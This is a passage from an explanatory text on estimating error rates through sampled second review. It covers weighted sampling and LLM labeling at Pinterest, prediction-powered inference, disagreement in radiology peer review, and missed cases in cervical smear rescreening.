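When a model can give every item its own risk score, strata are a coarse way to weight the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. Moderation has let these posts through so far, so the figure resembles a bad-approval rate in which each post counts once per view.

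Every day, software draws posts with chances proportional to

views × (risk score^γ + a small constant)

The scores come from the models Pinterest uses in moderation. The exponent γ controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. At 0 the scores have no effect, and Pinterest uses 1. The constant keeps every post's chance of selection above zero, and a new post without a score gets a substitute such as the day's median. The score affects only the chance of selection. A language model then labels the sampled posts against the written policy, and the calculation weights each label by the inverse of that post's chance of selection.

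Before a measure goes live, the language model that labels the posts has to perform well enough on a gold set of posts that policy experts have labelled, and its results have to come close to a majority vote of three human reviewers. Once the measure is live, people relabel a random part of the daily sample. These checks matter because weighting can't remove labelling errors. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, about half of the violations it reports are false.

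Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so the evidence that can be checked comes from a simulation. Dobi and colleagues generated 300,000 artificial posts, 0.5% of them violations, and repeatedly drew samples of 10,000. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Getting an interval that narrow without the scores would take over three times as many labels. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%.

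At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. A post scored 0.1 counts five times as much as one scored 0.5 when γ = 1, but about 620 times as much when γ = 4, so a few low-scoring posts largely determine the estimate. As a result, the 10,000 labels provided about as much information as 100 equally weighted ones.

The simulation also tested an outdated risk model. As the scores became worse at separating violations from harmless posts, the interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. A poor score therefore makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as each post's chance of being sampled is known and not too extreme.

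In production, sampling by score found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. The γ = 4 result shows why that ratio doesn't measure how much precision Pinterest gained.

### Accepted medical claims

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did the same weighting by hand in a small study, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. They built a system in which one language model answers cardiology questions and another, the verifier, checks each claim in the answer against European treatment guidelines. The verifier corresponds to the first reviewer, and the wrong claims it accepts correspond to bad approvals.

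A stronger model re-judged 300 accepted claims and disputed 11 of them. A practising internist then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the 289 undisputed ones, without seeing either model's verdict.

| Accepted claims | In the 300 | Reviewed by the internist | Wrong | Error rate | Each reviewed claim stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed by the stronger model | 11 | 11 | 3 | 27.3% | 1 |
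| Undisputed | 289 | 89 | 2 | 2.2% | 3.25 |
| Weighted total | 300 | 100 | 5 | 3.2% | |

The raw rate would be 5 in 100. Masimov and colleagues write that pooling the claims without weights would overstate the error rate roughly threefold, but by their own counts the unweighted rate is about 1.6 times too high.

Disputed claims were wrong twelve times as often as undisputed ones, so a doctor with limited time should check the disputed ones first. But the weighted counts imply that about 9.5 of the 300 claims were wrong. About 6.5 of those were claims that neither model disputed, so checking only the disputed claims would have found three.

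The overall figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%, because about two-thirds of it comes from two wrong claims. Two of the five errors were the same mistake in different answers (a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170), so they aren't fully independent. Only one expert judged the claims, and nobody checked that expert's judgments for mistakes.

### Letting a model grade everything

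If a model can judge an approval for a fraction of a cent, a team could have it judge all 48,500, but the share it flags can be a badly wrong estimate of the share that are bad. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated 50.0% of the treatment decisions proposed by medical AI systems as potentially unsafe. People with clinical training re-rated a sample weighted towards cases the model had marked as harmful, and senior physicians settled large disagreements. After correction for the uneven sampling, the human ratings gave an estimate of 23.5%.

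Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) set out in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, keeps the model's grades but uses people to correct them. The model grades everything, people grade a random subset, and the difference between the two on that subset corrects the model's overall rate:

estimated rate = model's rate on all approvals + (people's rate on the subset − model's rate on the subset)

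Suppose a model catches 80% of the bad approvals in the running example and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless ones. It flags about 1,760 approvals, or 3.6% of the total. In a random sample of 1,000, it would flag about 36 on average, while the second reviewer would find about eight bad ones, or 0.8%. The model's rate in the sample is therefore about 2.8 percentage points too high, and subtracting that from its 3.6% rate across all approvals gives an estimate of 0.8%.

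The correction removes the model's bias however bad the model is, but it can add noise. Here the standard error is about 0.56 percentage points, about twice the 0.29 that the second reviewer's 1,000 judgements would give without the model, because the number of false alarms in the subset varies a lot by chance. The usual remedy is to multiply the model's grades by a factor λ, which shrinks towards zero when the model is uninformative. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. With the best λ, about 0.18, the standard error falls to 0.27 points, only slightly better than without the model.

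How much a model can save depends on R², the squared correlation between its grades and people's. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that the number of human judgements falls by roughly R² when the pool of ungraded items is large. For a model that catches 80% of bad approvals, their formula gives the following:

| Harmless approvals that the model wrongly flags | R² | Human judgements needed to match 1,000 without a model |
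|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.14 | about 860 |
| 1% | 0.31 | about 690 |
| 0.1% | 0.69 | about 310 |

When bad approvals are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true alarms, and R² falls sharply. In the paper's melanoma example, only 1.8% of the skin images showed melanoma, and the best of three models ranked a melanoma above a harmless mole about 83% of the time. Using that model reduced the number of expert labels from 1,334 to 1,296. In a dataset of two cell types that were about equally common, a very accurate model reduced the number from 785 to 306. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) likewise finds that a corrected model judge has its largest advantage when the rate is near 50%.

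Small samples are also a problem, because the team has to estimate λ from the same few human judgements it uses to estimate the rate. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the tuned method can then do worse than ignoring the model. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between the model's judgements and the human ones exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.16 for 40 human judgements. A sample of 40 approvals will usually contain no bad ones, so the team can't tell from it whether the model recognises them. Using the same judgements for λ and the rate also tends to make the interval too narrow. The team can avoid this by splitting the sample in half and estimating the λ for each half from the other.

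When bad approvals are rare, the model's grades are more useful for choosing which approvals to re-review than for correcting the estimate from a random sample. The flags from the model that wrongly flags 3% of harmless approvals divide approvals into two strata, flagged and unflagged. Re-reviewing about 260 flagged approvals and 740 unflagged ones gives a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 2,800 re-reviews to match that. Using the same model only to correct the estimate from a random sample of 1,000 gives the precision of about 1,160 uncorrected re-reviews.

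Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine the two uses. In their method, people are more likely to grade items with uncertain model predictions, and inverse weights correct for the uneven selection. This depends on accurate uncertainty scores. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds that poor scores produce noisy estimates and wide intervals, partly because some selection probabilities become extreme. If the model's predictions are confident but wrong for a kind of bad approval, those approvals have a small chance of selection and so a large weight. In the two-stratum example, the model misses 80 bad approvals, and more than a quarter of samples would include none of them.

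## Disagreement between reviewers in radiology peer review

The calculations so far have treated the second reviewer's verdict as correct. Radiologists have compared one another's readings since the 1940s, and in published studies the share of reports with a significant discrepancy ranges from 0.4% to 22%. The first radiologist's skill explains only part of that range. Much of the rest depends on who the second reader is and what they know before they look.

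### How RADPEER works

In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's scheme, the second reviewer is whichever colleague reads the patient's next scan of the same area. *ACR RADPEER Committee White Paper with 2016 Updates*, by Goldberg-Stein, Frigini and colleagues, reports that more than 18,000 radiologists in over 1,100 groups took part. It also presents a revised scale with three scores, where the letter a marks a discrepancy that is unlikely to matter clinically and b marks one that is likely to. The examples below come from the College's *RADPEER User Instructions*.

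| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report | |
| 2a | Understandable miss, unlikely to matter | Small tear in a knee ligament |
| 2b | Understandable miss, likely to matter | Early lung cancer, visible on the old scan in retrospect |
| 3a | Radiologists should get it right most of the time, unlikely to matter | 2 cm bone cyst on a knee MRI |
| 3b | Radiologists should get it right most of the time, likely to matter | Small subdural haematoma (a bleed beside the brain) on a brain CT |

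An older version had a fourth score, for diagnoses that a radiologist should almost always make, so top-score rates from before and after the change aren't comparable. The scores cover false alarms as well as misses. In one 3b example, a radiologist mistakes a newborn's skin fold for a collapsed lung, and the newborn gets a chest tube.

The review is mostly unblinded. The American College of Radiology's *User Guide Radiologist* shows that the reviewer has the first report and a newer scan, and picks the first radiologist's ID number from a menu. The College says it can't tell whose number it is, because each group assigns its own. This keeps radiologists anonymous to the College but not to the colleagues who review them. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* adds that the reviewer may be a subordinate of the person under review.

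The software holds any score of 2b or higher until the practice's chair or a committee has reviewed the case, and they can change the score before it goes to the College. Lower scores go to the College without this review. The chair or committee can therefore clear a radiologist whom a reviewer wrongly faulted, but they have no reason to look at an error that the reviewer overlooked or excused.

### What the studies found

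O'Keeffe and colleagues report that reviewers in the Canadian workstation programme agreed with the first report in 99.1% of 1,705 completed reviews.

Merritt and Baram-Clothier's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* describes how, between 2002 and 2008, a panel of outside academic radiologists reviewed 200 to 300 randomly selected cases for each of 42 radiologists in five practices. The panel found significant errors in 3.5% of reports.

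*Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies in which a second radiologist read the same images. It leaves out screening and the checking of trainees. The range of 0.4% to 22% comes from this review.

Some studies hide the first report from the second reader. Guérin, Jamali and colleagues (2015), in *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans*, put 119 randomly chosen scans back into the next day's work at a Montreal hospital as if they were new. The eight neuroradiologists knew that a study was under way, but less than 1% of the patients they saw were part of it, so they couldn't guess which scans were being studied. In 15.1% of cases, one report included a clinically relevant finding that the other left out or contradicted, compared with the roughly 5% that Guérin and colleagues had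 expected.

The table sets these results beside three of the studies in Geijer and Geijer's review.

| Scans | Second reader | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,081 emergency head CTs | Specialist neuroradiologist | Clinically significant error | 0.4% |
| 1,705 outpatient scans, no CT or MRI | Colleague who had read the first report | Any disagreement | 0.7% |
| 11,222 CT, MRI and ultrasound scans | Group of colleagues | The report should change | 2.7% |
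| About 12,600 mixed scans | Panel of outside academics | Miss of an apparent finding, or gross error | 3.5% |
| 119 outpatient head CTs | Colleague who had not seen the first report | Relevant finding absent from one report, or contradicted | 15.1% |
| 773 cases referred to a children's hospital | Specialist in children's radiology | Major disagreement | 22% |

Merritt and Baram-Clothier write that their external rate of 3.5% is up to ten times the rates from internal RADPEER reviews. That is true of some internal rates, such as MD Anderson's, where compulsory reviews put about 0.36% of reports in the two most serious categories. But O'Keeffe and colleagues found 0.6% in the same categories and cite published rates from 0.2% to 3.0%, the highest of which is close to the external rate. The foundation that carried out the external reviews also published the abstract, whose conclusion favours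 the foundation's method.

The abstract also reports that individual radiologists' error rates ranged from less than 1% to more than 7%. Much of this range could be due to chance rather than differences in skill. With 200 to 300 cases each, 42 radiologists who all had a true error rate of 3.5% would typically have measured rates from about 1% to about 6%.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Most disagreements concern something the first radiologist missed, so the disagreement rate rises with the number of abnormal scans, as O'Keeffe and colleagues point out. This is the base-rate effect again. In Geijer and Geijer's review, specialists in children's radiology had major disagreements with 22% of the reports on children referred to their hospital, where many patients are seriously ill. Another study, of 3,865 X-rays of children's limbs, found errors in only 2.7%. Many of the Montreal patients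 were having a tumour or an old bleed monitored, whereas the Canadian programme excluded CT and MRI.

A more specialised second reader usually finds more discrepancies. In one study in the review, radiologists re-read body CTs that non-specialists had reported after hours. Core members of the abdominal imaging division found major discrepancies in 4.4% of 742 cases, while colleagues less closely tied to the division found them in 2.0% of 561. This gap reflects the second readers' specialisation rather than a difference in how carefully the first readers worked.

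When the specialists disagree with the first reader, they are mostly right. In the two studies that compared both readings with a final diagnosis, the second reading was more accurate in 84% of cases in one and 90% in the other. In many of the studies, nobody could check who was right because the second reader's opinion was also the reference standard. Geijer and Geijer warn that this can inflate the discrepancy rate.

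The threshold for counting a disagreement matters at least as much. When a second reader reviewed 512 CTs of trauma patients, 30% of the readings differed in some way, but the differences changed the care of only 2.3% of patients. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* covers 993 scans that trainees reported overnight and consultants then checked. The trainees' error rate could be given as 14.5% if every disagreement counts, 5.6% if only discrepancies that would alter treatment count, or 1.8% if only major ones do.

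Seeing the first report probably lowers the rate of disagreement a good deal. Guérin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of CT studies in which the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second reader knew the first report and 12.1% when they didn't. A reader who has just seen a plausible explanation for a patient's symptoms may stop looking. The sixfold gap is only a rough measure of this effect, because the two rates come from different studies and the interval around the 12.1% runs from 4.4% to 29.4%.

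A blind second reading can reveal that two reports contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. Guérin and colleagues also stress that some differences reflect only a judgement about what is worth mentioning. If exactly one of two equally good readers was wrong in each disagreement, the first reader's error rate in Montreal would be about 7.6%, half of the 15.1% disagreement rate.

Hindsight has the opposite effect. A RADPEER reviewer often has a scan taken months later, on which a faint shadow has grown into an obvious tumour, so they know exactly where to look on the old scan. The College's scale allows for this by treating an early lung cancer that is "difficult to diagnose prospectively" as an understandable miss. But the reviewer still has to judge whether the first radiologist should have noticed the shadow without knowing it was there, and the later scan is poor evidence of that,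 even though it is good evidence of what was wrong with the patient.

O'Keeffe and colleagues' scores suggest that reviewers are also lenient out of kindness to their peers. Minor disagreements usually outnumber serious ones, and in other RADPEER studies between 1.4% and 3.6% of reports received a 2, the mildest form of disagreement. The Canadian reviewers gave only two reports a 2 and ten reports a 3 or 4. O'Keeffe and colleagues suspect that some reviewers recorded small disagreements as agreement, though they also mention other explanations, including the absence of CT and MRI. They cite a study that found criticisms deserving a 2 in the comments attached to scores of 1. Reviewers also differ in how readily they find fault. Within a single institution, the share of reports that a radiologist scored 2 ranged from zero to 7.3%.

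The practice's quality committee upheld all ten of the serious disagreements in the Canadian programme, but no committee examined the 1,690 reports that reviewers had agreed with. If 1% of those reports contained an error, there would be about 17 errors in addition to the 12 recorded disagreements.

In *"Concordance" Revisited*, panels from three specialties re-judged 119 trainee-written abdominal CT reports that had counted as "concordant" with the final report. The abdominal radiologists gave the worst score to 13% of them, the emergency physicians to 18% and the internal medicine specialists to 5%. All three panels found serious differences among the supposed agreements, but their rates varied more than threefold because they disagreed about which differences were serious.

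### Measuring agreement with kappa

Percentage agreement is a misleading way to compare reviewers when errors are rare. Suppose two people each judge the same 1,000 approvals, and each flags ten as bad. If they never flag the same one, they still agree on 980 approvals, or 98%, because both of them left those alone. The kappa statistic corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

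κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each flagged items at random at their usual rate. Here it is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.02%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the two reviewers who never flag the same approval have a kappa of about −0.01, slightly worse than chance. If four of each reviewer's ten flags coincided, they would agree 98.8% of the time and kappa would be 0.39. With more than two reviewers, the formula can use the average agreement over all pairs.

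Bender and colleagues (2012), in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, used kappa to test the RADPEER scale. They took 25 cases from a hospital's database of known discrepancies, removed the reports and names, and gave 21 specialist radiologists the images, the reason for each scan and a description of the discrepancy. The radiologists only had to grade each discrepancy, not find it, and they used the older four-point version of the scale.

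Kappa was 0.11, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.16. Many practices send only scores of 3 and 4 for further review, so Bender and colleagues also checked whether raters agreed on which cases scored 3 or higher. Kappa rose only to 0.20. If half the scores had been 3 or higher, a kappa of 0.20 would mean that two randomly chosen raters agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The raters also disagreed in 20 of the 25 cases about whether there was a discrepancy at all. One dissenter among the 21 raters was enough to put a case in that group, so the figure sounds worse than it is. Bender and colleagues still concluded that the scale has "little worth", as the trade outlet Health Imaging reported, and questioned its use for comparing radiologists or hospitals.

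That conclusion is fair for grading, but the test is weaker evidence on whether radiologists can tell a sound report from a faulty one. Every case came from a file of discrepancies, and none were the ordinary scans on which nearly everyone agrees. In Montreal, the two readings of each scan had a kappa of 0.86 on whether there was any clinically relevant finding. The details still often differed, since two reports can both describe a scan as abnormal but list different abnormalities.

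The scale also leaves a lot to judgement. In the College's current examples, a small subdural haematoma on a brain CT is a 3b, but a 2b if it lies around the tentorium, a membrane above the cerebellum. A radiologist who remembers finding such bleeds easily will grade a missed one differently from a radiologist who once missed one too. Reviewers seem to agree more when the question is narrower. *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT* deals with one disease and mainly one kind of bone damage. Two radiologists scored the discrepancies between first and second reports, with a kappa of 0.67.

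Disagreement of this kind doesn't shrink as the sample grows. If a strict second reviewer would find 3% of approvals bad and a lenient one 1%, re-reviewing ten times as many approvals will only give a more precise estimate of the rate by one reviewer's standard. Having two reviewers judge some of the same approvals independently would reveal the disagreement, and a third judgement, or adjudication, can then settle the cases where they differ.

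When two readers disagree, the way a third resolves the dispute affects accuracy. An arbitrator sees both opinions and decides between them. In what Geijer and Geijer call pseudo-arbitration, the third reader judges the case without knowing what the dispute is about, and that reading is the deciding vote. In a 1978 study of 100 chest X-rays with eight radiologists, pseudo-arbitration was the most effective way of combining readings and reduced errors by 37%.

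### Software as the second reader

Software can read an old scan without seeing the first report or the later scan, and worry about offending colleagues doesn't affect its findings. Geijer and Geijer's review includes two small early comparisons of nodule detection in lung CTs. In the first, with 457 nodules in nine patients, one radiologist found 54% of the nodules, two found 67%, and one with detection software found 79%. The software also raised more false alarms, at 7.2% against 0.9% to 3.9% for the radiologists.

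In the second study, of 20 scans, one radiologist found 50% of the nodules, two found 63%, and one with software found 76% to 85%. But the software had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to help decide which nodules were real. Both studies measured how many nodules a reader finds on scans chosen for the purpose. They can't show how many errors the same software would find in a random sample of finished reports, where errors are rare and a radiologist would have to go through the false alarms. A lenient radiologist could dismiss some real errors along with them.

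*From Revisions to Insights* describes a language model that compares a preliminary report with the final version and lists the discrepancies, so that trainees can learn from them. Three neuroradiologists counted the discrepancies it missed and the ones it got wrong. Such a model could save people from comparing pairs of reports by hand, as one doctor did for the 119 scans in Montreal. But it works only from the text, so it can't reveal a finding that neither report mentions.

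### Learning from errors or counting them

Many radiologists have concluded that scoring random cases isn't worth the effort. Itri and colleagues found nothing worse than minor discrepancies in a year of random review in an abdominal imaging department, and they object to the low yield. Radiology Business reports that they also criticise RADPEER's lack of blinding and its unreliable scores, and say that radiologists often skip CT and MRI cases because those take longer. These are good reasons to distrust RADPEER's rates, but they aren't objections to choosing cases at random. Using volunteered cases doesn't solve these problems either, since someone in Itri's department still had to grade the 190 volunteered cases as minor, significant or major.

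Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020) write in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* that nearly 20 years of score-based review had produced no evidence that it meaningfully affects radiologists' performance, or that the scores measure performance validly. They recommend peer learning, in which radiologists go over one another's cases as a group and give feedback without grading the person. According to Radiology Business, radiologists at the health provider Kaiser Permanente gave a similar reason for switching to peer learning. The American College of Radiology's *Peer Learning Resources* also warn that staff who expect punishment will be reluctant to report mistakes, so nobody can learn from those mistakes.

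A practice that selects reports at random can estimate an error rate for the whole department much more easily than one for each radiologist, because the department's rate pools everyone's reviews. A hospital also needs the department's rate to know whether its reports are getting worse. Reviewers usually check too few of any one radiologist's reports to separate skill from luck, so Larson and colleagues are right that individual scores are poor evidence of a radiologist's performance. Calculating those scores is therefore the weakest reason for keeping random selection, though it is the usual one, as a summary by the American Roentgen Ray Society notes.

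Cases that radiologists volunteer can't be used to estimate that rate, and there may be very few of them. At one large academic hospital, radiologists could send a formal alert when their second opinion differed from a colleague's report. Radiology Business reports that they sent 114 alerts during a period with nearly 1.9 million reports, a rate of 0.006%. That is less than a hundredth of the Canadian programme's 0.7%, which is itself probably too low. The hospital's researchers acknowledge that radiologists may have underreported disagreements. The alerts were still useful, because more than half led to a change in the patient's treatment.

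Trends in volunteered cases are just as hard to interpret. If a department persuades its radiologists that nobody will be punished, they will submit more errors, and the count will rise even if the reports are improving. A falling count could mean that the reports are getting better or that radiologists have lost trust in the process.

Random cases can be reviewed without scoring individual radiologists. Harvey and colleagues' radiology department stopped using scores but kept selecting cases at random. According to Health Imaging, radiologists in each specialty meet in private, go through the selected reports and ask only whether each one should change. The 2.7% in the table above comes from this department's study of 11,222 scans and is a rate for the department as a whole. The radiologists still see the first report and know one another, so the figure may be too low for the same reasons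 as RADPEER's. A department could estimate any shortfall by sending a small random part of the sample for a blind second reading, as in Montreal.

The College has announced a replacement for RADPEER that combines the two approaches. RADPEER QI, due in the summer of 2026, keeps the scored reviews and adds case conferences and a record of what radiologists learn from them, according to the American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* page. A practice that uses both approaches will need to keep the randomly drawn cases separate from those chosen for teaching.

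## Errors both readers miss in cervical smear rescreening

Radiologists who check one another's reports often disagree about what counts as an error. In cervical screening, the larger problem has been second readers agreeing with negative reports that are wrong. Laboratory records don't distinguish these agreements from correct ones, so the first reader's results look better than they are. Researchers have measured how often this happens.

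### The 10% rule

The current text of a federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, requires US laboratories to rescreen at least 10% of the cases that their screeners read as negative. A supervisor or an experienced screener must finish the review before the laboratory reports the results, so the laboratory can correct any errors first. Screeners aren't supposed to know which slides the laboratory will pick.

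The sample has to be random but also include slides from patients with a higher than average chance of cervical cancer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Administrative Code* lets high-risk slides make up to half of the 10% sample. Pooling the random and high-risk slides without weights would overstate the laboratory's error rate, but the federal rule doesn't mention weighting.

The laboratory summarizes the review as a false negative proportion, which the CDC calls the false negative rate. A laboratory that rescreens a tenth of its negatives first multiplies the missed cases it finds by ten. If its screeners found 200 abnormal smears and the rescreen found two more, it estimates 20 missed cases. The proportion is then 20 / (20 + 200), or 9%, and the laboratory would report a sensitivity of 91%. The CDC puts the lowest achievable false negative proportion for manual screening at 5% and treats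 anything above 20% as a possible sign of a problem.

The laboratory also has to compare each screener's reviews with its overall figures, and it uses the 10% review to decide how many slides that person may read in a day, up to a maximum of 100.

### How much rescreening finds

According to Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most US laboratories that use rescreening report sensitivities well above 95%. Large crossover studies, in which readers judge slides without knowing the earlier result, consistently find that routine screening has a sensitivity of around 80%. A laboratory misses one abnormal smear in 25 at 96% sensitivity and one in five at 80%.

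Renshaw, Brimo and Auger mainly blame the rescreeners, who miss most of the errors they are supposed to find. Their evidence comes from *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests* (Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur, 2001), which used the results of a large prospective trial of AutoPap, a machine that scans slides for signs of abnormal cells. The trial had two arms and covered 25,124 slides, which made it possible to calculate error rates for people and for the machine, at both first screening and rescreening. An ordinary laboratory can't do this for its rescreeners because it has no separate way of knowing which of the slides it called negative are abnormal.

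| | Manual rescreening | AutoPap rescreening |
|---|---|---|
| Share missed, counting atypical cells of uncertain significance or worse | 73% | 34% |
| Cases found at that threshold | 11 | 80 |
| Share missed, counting only low-grade precancerous lesions or worse | 100% | 58.8% |
| Reduction in the laboratory's false negative rate | under 1% | 5.7% |

Manual rescreening therefore found 27% of the missed abnormalities at the lowest threshold, which the 2009 paper rounds to 30%, and none at the higher one. Both figures are imprecise because they come from few cases, especially at the higher threshold. At the lowest threshold, rescreening found 11 cases and missed 73%, which implies a total of about 41 and a 95% interval of about 16% to 42% for the share found. But even 42% is far below the 100% that a laboratory assumes when it calculates its false negative proportion without a correction.

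A weak rescreen misses errors, which makes the first screening look better than it is. In *Automated Cytology Workload*, a comment to a US advisory committee on laboratories, Gill (2012) gives three combinations of first screening and rescreening that all produce a false negative proportion of about 5%. The table applies them to 800 abnormal smears, assuming the laboratory rescreens every negative.

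| Found at first screening | Share of the rest found on rescreening | Missed cases that the laboratory learns of | False negative proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720 (90%) | 50% | 40 | 5.3% |
| 640 (80%) | 25% | 40 | 5.9% |
| 560 (70%) | 12.5% | 30 | 5.1% |

The third laboratory misses three times as many abnormal smears as the first but reports a slightly better figure. Gill, a cytology consultant, adds that laboratories have little incentive to rescreen well. He cites one that rescreened 200,000 smears in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 screeners. If the slides were evenly divided, each screener had about 3,100 rescreened. The CDC's table of studies includes a laboratory that rescreened at least a million smears over 15 years and found that 0.3% to 0.7% of its negatives were wrong. Even at 0.3%, each of the 33 should have had about nine errors, so it is hard to believe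 that they made none, unless the laboratory counted only serious lesions.

### Why the second reader misses the same slides

According to the CDC, a screener may overlook abnormal cells because there are only a few on the slide, because blood or inflammation hides them, or because the screener isn't paying attention. The first reader's lapse of attention doesn't affect the second reader, but a slide with six abnormal cells under a film of blood is just as difficult for both. The slides that a competent first reader misses are therefore mostly difficult ones.

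Two people who each find 80% of abnormal slides would together miss only 4% if their readings were independent. If the second finds just 27% of what the first missed, they together miss about 15%. The CDC assumes independence when it calculates that a laboratory with a 25% false negative rate would miss a lesion three years running only 1.6% of the time. The assumption is more reasonable there because each year's test uses a new sample of cells, whereas a rescreener looks at the same slide again.

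Rescreeners also see very few abnormal slides. In the CDC's worked example, 2.5% of the slides are abnormal at the first reading but only 0.5% at the second. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory task in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

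A study of breast screening, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same effect with real cancers. In what looked like their ordinary work, where 1% of cases had cancer, readers missed cancers that readers found in an experiment where half the cases had it. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, because readers had more reason to try hard when they thought the patients were real. These experiments didn't involve smears, so they can't show how much of the 73% comes from rarity and how much from difficult slides. The two causes would call for different remedies, because adding abnormal slides to the pile might help a reader who has stopped expecting them but won't make a faint abnormality easier to see.

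Rescreeners also know that a colleague has already read each slide they review as negative, which may make them less likely to disagree. Radiologists who have seen the first report seem to be affected in the same way.

### What a 30% second reviewer would report

Suppose the second reviewer in the running example recognises only 30% of bad approvals and never objects to a harmless one. A random sample of 1,000 contains about eight bad approvals, and the reviewer finds two or three. The team would estimate a bad-approval rate of about 0.25% instead of 0.82%, or about 120 bad approvals in the whole log instead of 400. If the team knew that the first reviewer had caught 100 bad actions, it would estimate that reviewer's miss rate at 55% instead of 80%.

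The reviewer would find nothing wrong in about one sample in 12. The team would then use the rule of three to report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, although the true rate is nearly three times that. If the reviewer's sensitivity later fell from 30% to 15%, the reported rate would halve even if the first reviewers had not improved.

Even if the reviewer judged all 48,500 approvals, the count would still be about 120. *False-Negative Rate of Papanicolaou Testing*, a survey by the Thai Society of Cytology, describes a large rescreening project. Between 2010 and 2014, the society recalled about a tenth of the negative slides directly from 124 laboratories, 330,075 in all. Rescreeners called 0.63% of them (about 2,080) abnormal and another 1.82% unsatisfactory. More than half of the abnormal findings were atypical cells of uncertain significance. The average false negative rate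 was 13.8%, counting only low-grade lesions or worse.

With so many slides, chance has little effect on the overall result, but the 13.8% false negative rate depends on how many of the missed lesions the rescreeners found. If they found only half, the true rate would be about 24%. The survey's results improved significantly after 2011, once the organisers had dealt with logistical problems. Better screening may explain that, but the rate could also have fallen because the rescreeners were finding fewer of the missed lesions.

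### A quick read before the main one

Prescreening reverses the order of the two readings. One screener looks at each slide briefly before anyone has reported it, and a different screener then reads it in full. Neither knows the other's result, and both see all the abnormal slides, including the obvious ones. The laboratory can then check how many abnormal slides the quick reader flagged out of those found at the full screening. This gives the quick reader's sensitivity, which rescreening negatives alone can't provide.

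Renshaw, Brimo and Auger describe prescreening at McGill University Health Center in Montreal, which covered 51,792 routine smears over 16 months. A screener spent 45 to 90 seconds per slide on about 20 slides a day, and wrote "review" or "negative" on a worksheet without marking the slide. If both this quick reader and the full screener called a slide negative, the laboratory reported it as negative. A pathologist settled the rest. When only the quick reader had flagged a slide, that person went back and marked the suspicious cells for the pathologist. The laboratory divided the full screeners' false negative rate by the quick readers' sensitivity to allow for errors that the quick readers had also missed.

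The laboratory's corrected sensitivity was 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, much closer to the figures from the blinded studies than to those from rescreening. Individual screeners ranged from 64% to 100%, though some of that variation was probably chance. One screener had only 281 slides, of which about nine would have been abnormal.

*Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening* (Schenck, Ellison and Hanselaar, 2003) pooled six studies and found that prescreeners had an average sensitivity of 64.9% for all abnormalities and 85.7% for high-grade lesions. Sensitivity was higher when they spent longer on each slide and lower when they had more work. These figures can't be fairly compared with the 27% for rescreening, because prescreeners see easy abnormal slides as well as hard ones, while the only abnormal slides rescreeners see are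 ones that someone has already missed.

The same difference limits the correction at McGill, which assumes that a quick reader spots slides the full screener missed as often as slides the full screener found. The missed slides are probably harder, so the 85% and 88% figures may still be too high. With prescreening, the second reader doesn't know the first result and the pile contains a larger share of abnormal slides, but an abnormal smear that both readers miss is still recorded as a correct negative.

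Renshaw, Brimo and Auger also tested a simpler indicator, the share of slides that each screener calls abnormal. In the first period, its correlation with measured sensitivity was 0.83 across 11 screeners. In the second, with 15 screeners and a slightly better laboratory, it was 0.28. A low rate of abnormal calls can therefore identify a poor screener when a laboratory is doing badly, but it is much less informative once most screeners are good.

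### Comparing prescreening with the 10% review

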